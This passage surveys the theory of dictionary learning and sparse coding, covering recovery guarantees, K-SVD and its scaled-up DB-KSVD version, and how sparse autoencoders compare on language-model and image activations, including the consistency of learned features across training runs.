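Tillmann proved in 2015 that finding a dictionary that gives the sparsest possible codes for a data set is NP-hard, and so is coming within a large factor of the best sparsity. This does not follow directly from the hardness of sparse coding, where the dictionary is given and may be a difficult one, while a learning algorithm could in principle choose a dictionary that makes coding easy.

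The algorithms with guarantees avoid the worst case by assuming that the data come from a favourable random process.

### Square dictionaries

Spielman and colleagues gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee. It looks for the rows of X, which contain the coefficients of one atom across all data vectors. Take the data vectors (2,0), (1,1), (3,3) and (1,0), built from the horizontal and diagonal atoms, and put them side by side:

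Y = [[2, 1, 3, 1], [0, 1, 3, 0]].

Subtracting the second row from the first gives (2, 0, 0, 1), the coefficients of the horizontal atom. The second row, (0, 1, 3, 0), is proportional to the coefficients of the diagonal atom. All combinations of the two rows except multiples of these have four nonzero entries. The sparsest nonzero combinations of the rows of Y therefore give the codes, and the codes give the atoms.

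Searching for the sparsest combination directly is hard, so the algorithm minimises the ℓ1 norm instead, with a constraint built from a data vector to exclude the all-zero combination. This linear program tends to return the coefficients of whichever atom is strongest in that vector. The algorithm repeats this for every data vector and keeps the d sparsest results that are linearly independent. With high probability, it recovers the dictionary and coefficients exactly if k is at most on the order of √d and the number of data vectors is at least on the order of d² log² d.

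The method fails for overcomplete dictionaries because linear combinations of the d rows of Y span at most d dimensions, while X has m > d independent rows. For example, with three atoms in a plane, combinations of the two rows of Y can't produce all three independent rows of X.

### Grouping the data by atom

In the overcomplete case, K-SVD faces a circular problem. It needs good atoms to find the codes and good codes to find the atoms. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, broke the circle by finding out which data vectors share an atom before they knew any atoms:

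1. Connect two data vectors if their inner product is above 0.5 in absolute value. When the atoms overlap little and the nonzero coefficients are at least 1 in size, connected vectors almost always have an atom in common.
2. Take a connected pair. For every third vector, count how many other vectors connect to all three.
3. If the count is high, the three vectors share an atom, because most vectors that contain this atom connect to all of them. Put the third vector in the pair's group.
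4. Discard groups that mix several atoms. For each remaining group, compute the direction of greatest variance, which is close to the shared atom.

The last step closely resembles K-SVD's atom update, except that K-SVD forms its groups from its current codes, which may be wrong. The counting in steps 2 and 3 works only if it is rare for three atoms to appear together more often than chance would predict. Otherwise, three vectors without a common atom could also share many connections.

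Agarwal and colleagues independently found algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries at about the same time. According to Arora, Ge and Moitra, one algorithm required random coefficients of 1 or −1, and the other alternated between updating codes and atoms but needed a good starting dictionary. Both limited k to the order of d^(1/4) or d^(1/6). For 768 dimensions, that is about 5 or 3, ignoring constants.

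### Why alternating updates converge

Practitioners mostly kept using simple alternating algorithms. These were faster than the first algorithms with guarantees, needed less data and found better solutions, according to Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*. They therefore set out to explain why such algorithms work, and analysed one that resembles Olshausen and Field's. Suppose every nonzero coefficient has a size of at least C, and the estimated atoms are already close to the true ones. Each round then has three steps:

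1. Take the inner product of each data vector with every estimated atom. Keep the values of at least C/2 in size as the code, and set the rest to zero.
2. Subtract the resulting reconstruction from the data vector to get a residual.
3. For each atom, multiply the residuals by the sign of that atom's coefficient, average them, and move the atom a small step in the resulting direction.

The proof begins by showing that step 1 finds the correct supports and signs. Each inner product is roughly the atom's true coefficient plus interference from the other active atoms. Since the coefficients have random signs, most of the interference cancels. If the atoms overlap little, the rest is almost always too small to push an inactive atom's inner product above C/2 in magnitude or an active atom's below it.

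Suppose an atom's true direction is (0.96, 0.28) but its current estimate is (1, 0). Its coefficient is 1, and another atom at right angles to both directions is also active, with coefficient 1 in half the vectors and −1 in the other half. The other atom's contribution cancels in the average, which leaves (0.96, 0.28). The code gives the estimated atom a coefficient of 0.96, so its reconstruction is (0.96, 0). The average residual is therefore (0, 0.28), which points almost directly from the estimate to the true atom. Moving the estimate by half this residual gives (1, 0.14) and reduces its distance to the true atom from 0.28 to 0.15. Vectors in which the first atom's coefficient is −1 have the opposite residual, and multiplying by the sign in step 3 corrects for this.

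The other atoms generally aren't at right angles to the true atom, so their estimated coefficients include some of it and the reconstruction subtracts too much of it. This bias is small because each of the other atoms is present in only about k/m of the true atom's appearances, and the total error from all of them is on the order of k/d. Each round therefore reduces the distance to the true atom by a constant factor until the distance is about as small as the bias. Arora and colleagues also give a modified rule that removes nearly all the bias. Before computing the codes used to update an atom, it removes from every other atom the part that lies along the one being updated.

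### How close does the start have to be?

The proof requires each estimated atom to start within a distance on the order of 1/log d of the true one, where d is the dimension. For 768 dimensions, with the unspecified constant set to 1, this distance is 0.15, which corresponds to an inner product of about 0.99. The K-SVD experiments used about the same value as their threshold for counting an atom as recovered. With that constant, the convergence theorem therefore applies only when the starting atoms are already about as accurate as those the experiments counted as recovered.

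Arora and colleagues give a separate initialization procedure. It picks two data vectors and weights each remaining vector by the product of its inner products with both. If the two chosen vectors share exactly one atom, the weighted data vary most along that atom, so their leading singular vector is a usable starting estimate of it. The procedure doesn't require the number of atoms in advance.

K-SVD has no such initialization procedure and usually starts from random data vectors. Arora and colleagues did not know how to analyse this initialization, and listed its success among the "mysterious properties" of alternating algorithms. Their proof only partly explains K-SVD's behaviour, because K-SVD also computes its sparse codes and updates its dictionary differently.

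### The assumptions side by side

In the table, μ is again the mutual coherence. The limits on k and the numbers of data vectors leave out constant factors, except in the first row.

| Result | Atoms | Limit on k | Overlap of atoms | Codes | Start | Data vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness, Aharon and colleagues; Hillar and Sommer | any m | half the spark | spark only | every support occurs | not relevant | (k + 1) per support |
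| Uniqueness, Spielman and colleagues | m = d | d | linearly independent | random supports and signs | not relevant | d log d |
| Algorithm, Spielman and colleagues | m = d | √d | linearly independent | random supports and signs | any | d² log² d |
| Algorithms, Agarwal and colleagues | m > d | d^(1/4) or d^(1/6) | low μ | random signs in one version | close, in one version | at least m² |
| Grouping, Arora, Ge and Moitra | m > d | smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/(μ log d) | low μ | random signs, minimum size, few triples | any | (m²/k² + mk²) log m |
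| Alternating updates, Arora and colleagues | m proportional to d | 1/(μ log d) | low μ | random signs, minimum size, similar frequencies | within 1/log d | mk per round, times log factors |

The limit of 1/(μ log d) is only a logarithmic factor below the coherence limit for a known dictionary, so in theory learning the atoms requires little extra sparsity. But at realistic sizes the limit is very low. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.19 and 1/(μ log d) is about 0.8, which is less than one active atom. Even the lowest possible coherence, 0.033, gives a limit of only 4 or 5. The true constants could raise or lower these values.

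Barak and colleagues proved in 2014 that a different method works when k is almost proportional to d, but its running time becomes exponential if the atoms must be accurate enough to be useful.

### How noise raises the amount of data

Jung and colleagues (2016) studied how much data any method would need, however long it ran, assuming Gaussian coefficients and Gaussian noise. As Valentin and colleagues summarise the result, the required number of samples is at least proportional to the square of the number of atoms, m, and inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the number of atoms quadruples this minimum, and halving the signal-to-noise ratio doubles it. Going from 4,096 atoms to the 16 million in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder would multiply the minimum by about 15 million.

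This is compatible with the alternating algorithm's need for only about mk vectors per round, because the two results concern different problems. Arora and colleagues leave noise out of their proofs, and with mk vectors they guarantee recovery of each atom only to within an error on the order of √(k/d). For k = 40 and d = 768, that is 0.23 if the constant is 1.

### Features that always occur together

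Some dictionaries remain ambiguous with unlimited, noise-free data. Suppose the horizontal and vertical atoms are always active together with equal coefficients a. Every data vector is then

a(1,0) + a(0,1) = (a,a) = √2·a · (1,1)/√2.

The diagonal atom reproduces all the data with one coefficient instead of two, so a method that looks for the sparsest codes will prefer it to the two true atoms.

Letting the coefficients vary independently does not help if sparsity is the only guide. The data are then vectors (a,b), and the horizontal and diagonal atoms reproduce them just as well:

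(a,b) = (a − b)(1,0) + √2·b · (1,1)/√2.

Both dictionaries use two atoms and have zero error. Any two atoms in this plane that don't lie on the same line also give zero error, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

Other active atoms don't resolve the ambiguity either. The uniqueness proof identifies single atoms by intersecting the subspaces that the supports span. Every support contains both of the paired atoms or neither, so any intersection that contains one of them contains the whole plane spanned by the pair. Peng and colleagues make the same point about language model features that always occur together in the training data.

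Additional assumptions sometimes make it possible to separate two such features. Independent component analysis, which relies on independence rather than sparsity, can separate them if their coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian. If the two coefficients are always equal, no method can separate the features using these data alone.

### Which assumptions are implausible for language?

The uniqueness theorems for overcomplete dictionaries require every combination of k atoms to appear in the data. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for language model features likewise requires a rich set of inputs for every combination. Real text may not meet this requirement, because its features don't combine at random. A feature for Hungarian text may hardly ever occur with one for medieval heraldry, and some combinations may have no sensible example.

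Other features occur together too often. Arora and colleagues assume that, for every pair of features, the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would if they were independent stays below a constant. Suppose 1% of texts are about sport and a tenth of those are about tennis. If the two features were independent, they would occur together in 0.001% of texts. But every text about tennis is also about sport, so they occur together in 0.1%, which makes the ratio 100. The rarer the broad topic, the higher the ratio.

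They also assume that all atoms are about equally common. Wang and colleagues used a more realistic distribution in their artificial data, in which the most common of the 100 atoms had about 250 times the sampling weight of the rarest. The frequencies of language features probably vary much more. If a feature occurs in one text in a million, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 100 million texts, whatever the algorithm.

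The assumption of random signs also fits learned features poorly, because a feature such as "mentions Wimbledon" is either present or absent and has no natural opposite. Proofs that rely on random signs then don't apply, although recovery might still succeed. Arora, Ge and Moitra prove a version that doesn't need this assumption, but it limits k to about d^(1/4), or about 5 in 768 dimensions, ignoring constants.

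Finally, the overcomplete-dictionary algorithms that threshold inner products need a clear gap between active and inactive features. A text can mention a topic in passing, so the topic's coefficient may be anywhere between zero and a large value. No cut-off then separates the two groups cleanly, and the weakest features are the hardest to distinguish from interference.

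## Do sparse autoencoders solve the problem as well as the classical algorithms?

A sparse autoencoder can do worse than the classical algorithms in two ways. Its encoder may output poor codes even when the dictionary is good, or its training may produce a poor dictionary. The first shortfall, called the amortisation gap, is the difference between the codes that the encoder computes in one pass and the best codes that optimising for each input separately would find with the same dictionary.

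### What training can repair

An encoder that keeps the two largest inner products reconstructs (3,1) as (5,2), because the horizontal and diagonal atoms overlap. Training can correct this if the same atoms always occur together. If every data vector combined the horizontal and diagonal atoms, the encoder could learn the weights (1,−1) for the horizontal atom and (0,√2) for the diagonal one, which would give both coefficients exactly.

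Now suppose that other vectors combine the horizontal and vertical atoms. For those, the right weights for the horizontal atom are (1,0). The encoder has only one set of weights per atom, so it can't be right for both kinds of vector. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1,−0.5), which assigns (3,1) a horizontal coefficient of 2.5, when the true value is either 2 or 3. Training finds the weights that work best on average over the training data, so combinations that were rare in training tend to get the least accurate coefficients.

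Gao and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction error comes from the coefficients alone. They kept the atoms that trained encoders selected and optimised only the sizes of the nonzero coefficients. This noticeably lowered the error of both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. The ReLU coefficients mostly grew, as expected, since the ℓ1 penalty used in training shrinks them. The TopK coefficients changed less and in no particular direction. Refitting the coefficients can't correct errors caused by selecting the wrong atoms.

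### Why one pass is not enough

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some of the gap remains however long one trains. They assume that there are more atoms than dimensions, that codes may have two or more active atoms, and that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so that a better algorithm could recover every code. A linear layer followed by a ReLU still can't recover them all:

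1. When only atom i is active, with coefficient 1, unit i of the encoder must output 1.
2. When atoms i and j are both active with coefficient 1, unit i must still output 1. Contributions add up before the ReLU, so atom j must contribute exactly zero to unit i.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each unit responds only to its own atom. The m × m table of responses is then the identity matrix, which has rank m.
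4. The responses are linear functions of a data vector with d entries, so the table has rank d at most. Since d is smaller than m, this is a contradiction.

The conflict appears in a small example with three unit atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and non-negative coefficients. Every point has exactly one code with at most two atoms. If one atom is active with coefficient 1, the input's inner product is 1 with that atom and −0.5 with each of the others, so the ReLU gives the exact code. If two atoms are active with coefficient 1, the input's inner product with each of them is 0.5, so the encoder finds the right atoms but halves their coefficients. Doubling the weights corrects the second case but makes the coefficient in the first case 2 instead of 1. TopK has the same problem because it leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

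The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code and does not quantify the error. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder finds the right atoms for most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary. Experiments are needed to determine how much the gap matters in practice.

### Learned iterative thresholding

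Gregor and LeCun had proposed a compromise between one pass and a full search in 2010, in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Their starting point was iterative soft thresholding, whose update one can write as

x ← soft(ηDᵀy + (I − ηDᵀD)x),

where "soft" stands for soft thresholding. The first term is what a one-pass encoder computes. The second corrects the current code for overlaps between atoms. Gregor and LeCun kept this form but ran only a few rounds, and trained the two matrices and the thresholds so that the result came close to the codes of a slow, accurate solver. The method is known as LISTA, for learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm.

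In the untrained algorithm, the second term removed the vertical atom from the code of (3,1) in the second round. A one-pass encoder has no connections between atoms, so it cannot remove the atom this way.

The rank argument no longer applies, because each round thresholds the result of the previous one. But the correction matrix has an entry for every pair of atoms. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, that is 268 million entries, about seven times as many as in the encoder's first matrix. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also notes that LISTA treats the dictionary as given, and like any trained encoder, it depends on its training examples.

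### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three active atoms per vector. They compared a one-pass encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has an additional hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises each code separately. They also tested a variant that kept the autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an optimisation for each input. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and estimated coefficients, after matching the learned atoms to the true ones.

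When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the best MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. When they were given the true dictionary instead, the MLP was nearly 10% ahead, and optimising each code did best.

When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, which is the usual task, sparse coding predicted the coefficients over 10% better than any other method. Sparse coding and the MLP both found atoms about 10% closer to the true ones than the autoencoder did. Optimising the codes helped little with the autoencoder's learned dictionary, although it had worked best with the true dictionary. This suggests that the learned atoms were limiting the result.

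These problems are tiny, and basis pursuit starts to fail on random dictionaries of this shape at three active atoms in 8 dimensions. A larger test, with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms, is less open to that objection, and there the MLP's lead over the one-pass encoder was slightly larger. When some atoms were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all the methods did worse at the usual task and sparse coding lost part of its advantage.

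O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which have 768 dimensions. To judge interpretability, they had GPT-4o write an explanation for each of 500 atoms per method, and had a second copy use the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The last column gives the median score, where 1 is perfect:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active atoms | Unused atoms | Interpretability |
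|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP did better than the autoencoder while using fewer active atoms. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find unnatural features, but the MLP is still an amortised encoder, so its result does not favour the classical approach. Sparse coding had the highest error, but it used about half as many atoms, so the errors are hard to compare. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised sparse coding for this scale and that the MLP's large lead in interpretability still needs an explanation.

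### Encoders built from matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replace the one-pass encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. With the three-atom dictionary, their autoencoder, MP-SAE, reconstructs (3,1) exactly instead of as (5,2).

Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, MP-SAE doesn't refit the earlier coefficients after choosing each atom, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the residual was often nearly orthogonal to all the chosen atoms. MP-SAE also needs much more computation than a single pass over the atoms, unless one stores the inner products between them. With 16,384 atoms, 2,304 dimensions and k = 40, comparing the residual with every atom 40 times takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, while one pass takes 38 million.

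A lower reconstruction error doesn't mean the method has found the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several autoencoders on artificial data with known features and varied how much the features overlapped. With more overlap, most autoencoders reconstructed the data less accurately. MP-SAE reconstructed it more accurately, but its atoms and codes matched the true features less closely. The paper concludes that a flexible encoder can use the overlap to lower the error without learning the features, and suggests this may be why simple encoders are hard to outperform.

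The three-atom dictionary shows how this can happen. Suppose (3,1) came from the code (2, 0, √2). Matching pursuit returns (3, 1, 0), which reconstructs the signal exactly but uses the vertical atom instead of the diagonal one. The inner-product encoder picks the two correct atoms but reconstructs the signal with a squared error of 5.

### Better codes on a fixed dictionary

Another option is to leave training unchanged and search for better codes afterwards. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for dictionaries that save storage by giving each atom only a few nonzero entries. It measured how much of a language model's prediction quality survives when reconstructions replace its activations, with 1 meaning all of it. With seven nonzero entries per atom, replacing the trained encoder with an iterative form of orthogonal matching pursuit raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and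 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Much of these dictionaries' apparent weakness therefore came from the encoder.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested instead whether better codes recover the true features, and reached a different conclusion. Autoencoders trained on artificial data did badly on combinations of features held out from training. Replacing the encoder with FISTA, a faster form of iterative soft thresholding, did not solve the problem, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested.

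These findings are compatible, because a better search improves reconstruction from the available atoms but can't correct the atoms themselves. The experiments by O'Neill and colleagues also fit this explanation. The evidence from artificial data therefore suggests that the dictionary is the larger problem, and the next question is whether a classical learning algorithm would find a better one.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates found better atoms than an autoencoder on small problems, but both methods failed when there were many features. On real activations, a learned dictionary with FISTA did better than TopK autoencoders in classification tests on all eight Gemma-2-2B data sets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat a classifier using the raw activations.

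### Scaling K-SVD to language models

K-SVD itself was long too slow for such comparisons. Earlier implementations had handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of vectors. Valentin and colleagues developed Double-Batch K-SVD (DB-KSVD) to handle thousands of dimensions and millions of vectors. It still alternates between coding the data and updating each atom together with its coefficients, with four main changes:

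- Coding uses plain matching pursuit and, like Batch-OMP, works from stored inner products. A code typically takes less than a millisecond.
- Many processors update atoms at the same time. With 128 of them, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms takes 32 turns, and all processors share their results after each turn. This lies between the original one-by-one updates and the fully parallel version that had worked poorly for Aharon and colleagues.
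- The atom update computes only the first singular vector, from the matrix EEᵀ. That matrix is d × d however many data vectors use the atom.
- Each round uses a fresh batch of 65,536 data vectors instead of the whole data set.

Valentin and colleagues ran 40 rounds, which used 2.6 million activation vectors. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20 on Gemma-2-2B, a full run took about 8 minutes. Extrapolating from a smaller problem, they estimate that the original 2006 K-SVD would have needed over 30 days. Rubinstein and colleagues published a faster version in 2008, so the gain over the best earlier method is probably smaller. The speed depends on the settings. On the same processors, one batch took 11 seconds with k = 40 but 338 seconds with k = 80, because each atom then appeared in more codes. With 16,384 atoms and k = 80, a batch took 42 seconds.

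### How DB-KSVD compared with autoencoders

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Valentin and colleagues used six of its measures:

- Loss recovered: how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations.
- Automated interpretability: whether a language model can explain an atom well enough to predict where it is active.
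- Absorption: how often a general feature goes missing because a more specific atom takes its place.
- Sparse probing: how well a few atoms identify a known property of the text.
- Spurious correlation removal: whether switching off a few atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.
- Attribute-value entanglement: whether one can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

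With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the ordinary ReLU autoencoder on every measure except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing. It was also generally competitive with the newer autoencoders, except on automated interpretability. The results with 16,384 atoms were similar, but DB-KSVD did better than almost all the autoencoders on absorption. Valentin and colleagues found the same pattern on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, though they had no autoencoder results there for attribute-value entanglement.

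They also compared the methods on about 1.3 million images, using DINOv2, a vision model that turns each image into a vector. The small version has 384 dimensions and the base version 768. Both dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, and matching pursuit computed the codes for both, so differences in the scores should reflect the dictionaries rather than the encoders. In each pair, the TopK autoencoder comes first and DB-KSVD second:

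| Model | k | Variance explained | Probing with one atom | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.781 / 0.796 |
| Small | 32 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.723 / 0.817 |
| Small | 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.924 / 0.861 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| Base | 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.794 / 0.804 |
| Base | 32 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.797 / 0.802 |
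| Base | 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.942 / 0.926 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

In every row, DB-KSVD explained more of the variance and had more interpretable atoms, though sometimes only slightly more. The autoencoder was always better at identifying an image's class from a single atom. Its lead shrank when the classifier could use five atoms. On the base model with k = 16, for instance, the autoencoder scored 0.972 and DB-KSVD 0.965. The autoencoder's atoms therefore seem to correspond more closely to single classes, while DB-KSVD spreads the same information over several atoms.

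Using matching pursuit for both somewhat favors DB-KSVD, because its atoms were trained for matching pursuit and the autoencoder's were trained for a different encoder.

### Duplicate atoms and negative coefficients

The weaker interpretability on Gemma may have to do with near-duplicate atoms. Valentin and colleagues computed each atom's largest inner product with any other atom and found a cluster of values close to 1 in the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms. The values were generally larger at small k. If two atoms are almost the same, small differences between inputs determine which of them is active, and neither is active every time their shared feature is present. Aharon and colleagues had dealt with such pairs by replacing one of the two atoms.

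Valentin and colleagues tried a different remedy, borrowed from Matryoshka autoencoders. They divided the 4,096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and fitted each group to what the earlier groups left unexplained. They split the k active atoms equally among the groups. This reduced the overlaps and improved interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. With 16,384 atoms, the overlaps were fairly small even without the groups, and adding the groups no longer clearly improved interpretability. Valentin and colleagues leave open whether the original improvement came from better atoms or from codes that were easier to find.

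The signs of the coefficients could also play a part. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients in the image tests were negative, whereas standard autoencoders allow only positive ones. An atom that allows both signs can represent two opposite directions, which would take two atoms in a standard autoencoder, so DB-KSVD can represent more with 4,096 atoms. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that allow both signs. With half as many atoms, these autoencoders matched or came close to the reconstruction quality of an ordinary gated autoencoder in all six tests on language models. But when the researchers examined the atoms without knowing which method had produced them, the positive and negative sides rarely had recognisably opposite meanings. If DB-KSVD's atoms are similar, many of them may represent two unrelated things, and a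 single explanation would describe them poorly.

### Are both methods near the limit?

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two very different methods may reach similar scores because both are close to the theoretical limit for problems of this size. Their image results count against this as a general claim. On the small model with k = 64, DB-KSVD left 5.8% of the variance unexplained and the autoencoder left 13.4%, so the autoencoder's atoms were well short of what was possible. In single-atom probing, the autoencoder did better, so DB-KSVD was short of what was possible there.

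Where the scores do match, the measures may be too coarse to separate the methods. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4, the usual loss-recovered score was 98.2%, but the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Two dictionaries of quite different quality can therefore both score close to the maximum on this measure. Probing may have a similar problem, because randomly chosen image patches did almost as well as learned atoms in Coates and Ng's classification tests. Valentin and colleagues report no scores for a dictionary of randomly chosen activation vectors, which would show how much of each score comes from learning.

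Both methods also aim for a low squared error with few active atoms. If the dictionary that best meets this objective isn't the true one, better optimisation won't help. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders mix correlated features when the sparsity level is too low, even if the true features are orthogonal.

Even with the right objective, both methods could get stuck in equally poor solutions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, an autoencoder and a classical algorithm both learned poor dictionaries from artificial data with many features, although the true dictionary allowed nearly perfect recovery. The classical algorithm was not K-SVD and the data were not activations, so the result doesn't prove that DB-KSVD has the same problem, but it does show that two different methods can both fall far short of the limit. DB-KSVD stopped improving after about 1.3 million vectors, but this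 is only weak evidence that it reached the limit, because an algorithm also stops improving at a local minimum.

A more direct test would be to run DB-KSVD on artificial data as large as the Gemma problem and count how many of the known atoms it finds. Another would be to start DB-KSVD from a trained autoencoder's dictionary on real activations. If the error fell substantially while k and the sign rule stayed the same, the autoencoder had not been near the limit. A third would be to compare the atoms the two methods learned, because similar scores are much weaker evidence than similar atoms.

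## Do dictionaries learned from neural networks meet the recovery conditions?

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a neural network, or whether it has one, so researchers can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found it. They can still measure some of what the recovery theorems require:

- Coherence: how much the learned atoms overlap, pair by pair.
- Conditioning: whether atoms that are active together behave almost like orthogonal ones.
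- Agreement: whether training again from a different random start gives the same atoms and codes.

Near-duplicate atoms in DB-KSVD's smaller dictionaries and opposite atoms in many sparse autoencoders limit the classical coherence guarantee to codes with one active atom. Conditioning and agreement are more informative than coherence because they don't depend only on the worst pair of atoms.

### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

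If two runs both recover the true dictionary, their atoms must be the same up to order, sign and scale. If the atoms differ in any other way, at least one run is wrong. Two paired atoms with an inner product of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart, so at least one is 18 degrees or more from the true atom. The K-SVD experiments counted an atom as recovered only if it was within about 8 degrees of the true one.

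This argument assumes that the dictionary has no spare atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained autoencoders with 160 atoms on artificial data with only 80 features. The best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the dictionaries from two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because the surplus atoms differed between runs.

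Agreement between runs isn't sufficient because every run can make the same mistake. For example, if the horizontal and vertical atoms always occurred together with equal coefficients, every run of a good algorithm would learn the diagonal atom instead.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a likely example in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders whose developers had used the same random seed for all of them.

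### How many atoms do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the atoms and once for the encoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

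Only 42% of the atoms passed this test. For an autoencoder with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Some of the atoms without counterparts were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The atom matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same atom.

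Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They paired only the atoms, also with the Hungarian algorithm, and averaged the absolute inner products of all the pairs. For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80. Atoms that were active more often were more consistent:

| Activations per million tokens | Atoms | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
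| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

They also had a language model explain each atom and rate the similarity of paired atoms' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The remaining pairs, about a sixth of the total, scored between 1.7 and 4.1, depending on their similarity. Many of these pairs probably represent different things, even though the average across the whole dictionary is high.

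### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. If 42% of the atoms have a partner with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have one with a similarity of 0.69, the average is 0.80, but only 42% pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, which makes their test stricter.

The settings differed too. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms, trained on a different part of the network, and chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest agreement across three runs. Their 0.80 is what tuning for agreement can achieve, and an autoencoder tuned for low reconstruction error may be less consistent.

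The studies also rank architectures differently. Song and colleagues found TopK and the closely related BatchTopK the most consistent on Pythia. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 penalty than with TopK. The models and settings differ, so neither result establishes a general ranking.

Song and colleagues support their preference for TopK with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. A TopK autoencoder lets at most k atoms be active, and if it also has zero error, suitable data and a large enough spark, its dictionary is unique. In their smallest test, with 16 atoms and k = 3, the 50,000 data vectors covered each possible support about 89 times, and TopK reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true atoms, versus 0.63 for ReLU. With 16,384 atoms, there are over 700 billion combinations of just three atoms, so their 500 million training tokens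 could not cover every possible support. Real autoencoders don't reach zero error either, so the theorem can't explain the 0.80.

### The same atoms with different codes

Agreement on the atoms doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes, as the theorem by Nelson and colleagues about alternative encoders shows.

In the simplest case of their proof, k = 2, the dictionary contains the horizontal and vertical atoms and two more in the same plane, for instance along (2,1) and (1,2). The vector (3,1) is then 3 times the horizontal atom plus the vertical one. It is also 3.73 times the atom along (2,1) minus 0.75 times the one along (1,2). Two runs could therefore learn exactly these four atoms and still represent the vector with different active atoms. For larger k, the two representations share the other k − 2 active atoms.

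The construction is artificial because, with k = 40 in 768 dimensions, all the atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, which would fit few real activations. It proves that codes can be ambiguous even when the atoms are stable, but how often this happens in practice would have to be measured.

### Checking only the supports that occur

The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out such ambiguity, but checking it requires examining every group of 2k atoms. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version that applies only to groups formed by combining the atoms used by two inputs in the data. Any code that uses only atoms from such a group must produce a vector of nearly the same length as the code, within a tolerance set by a constant δ.

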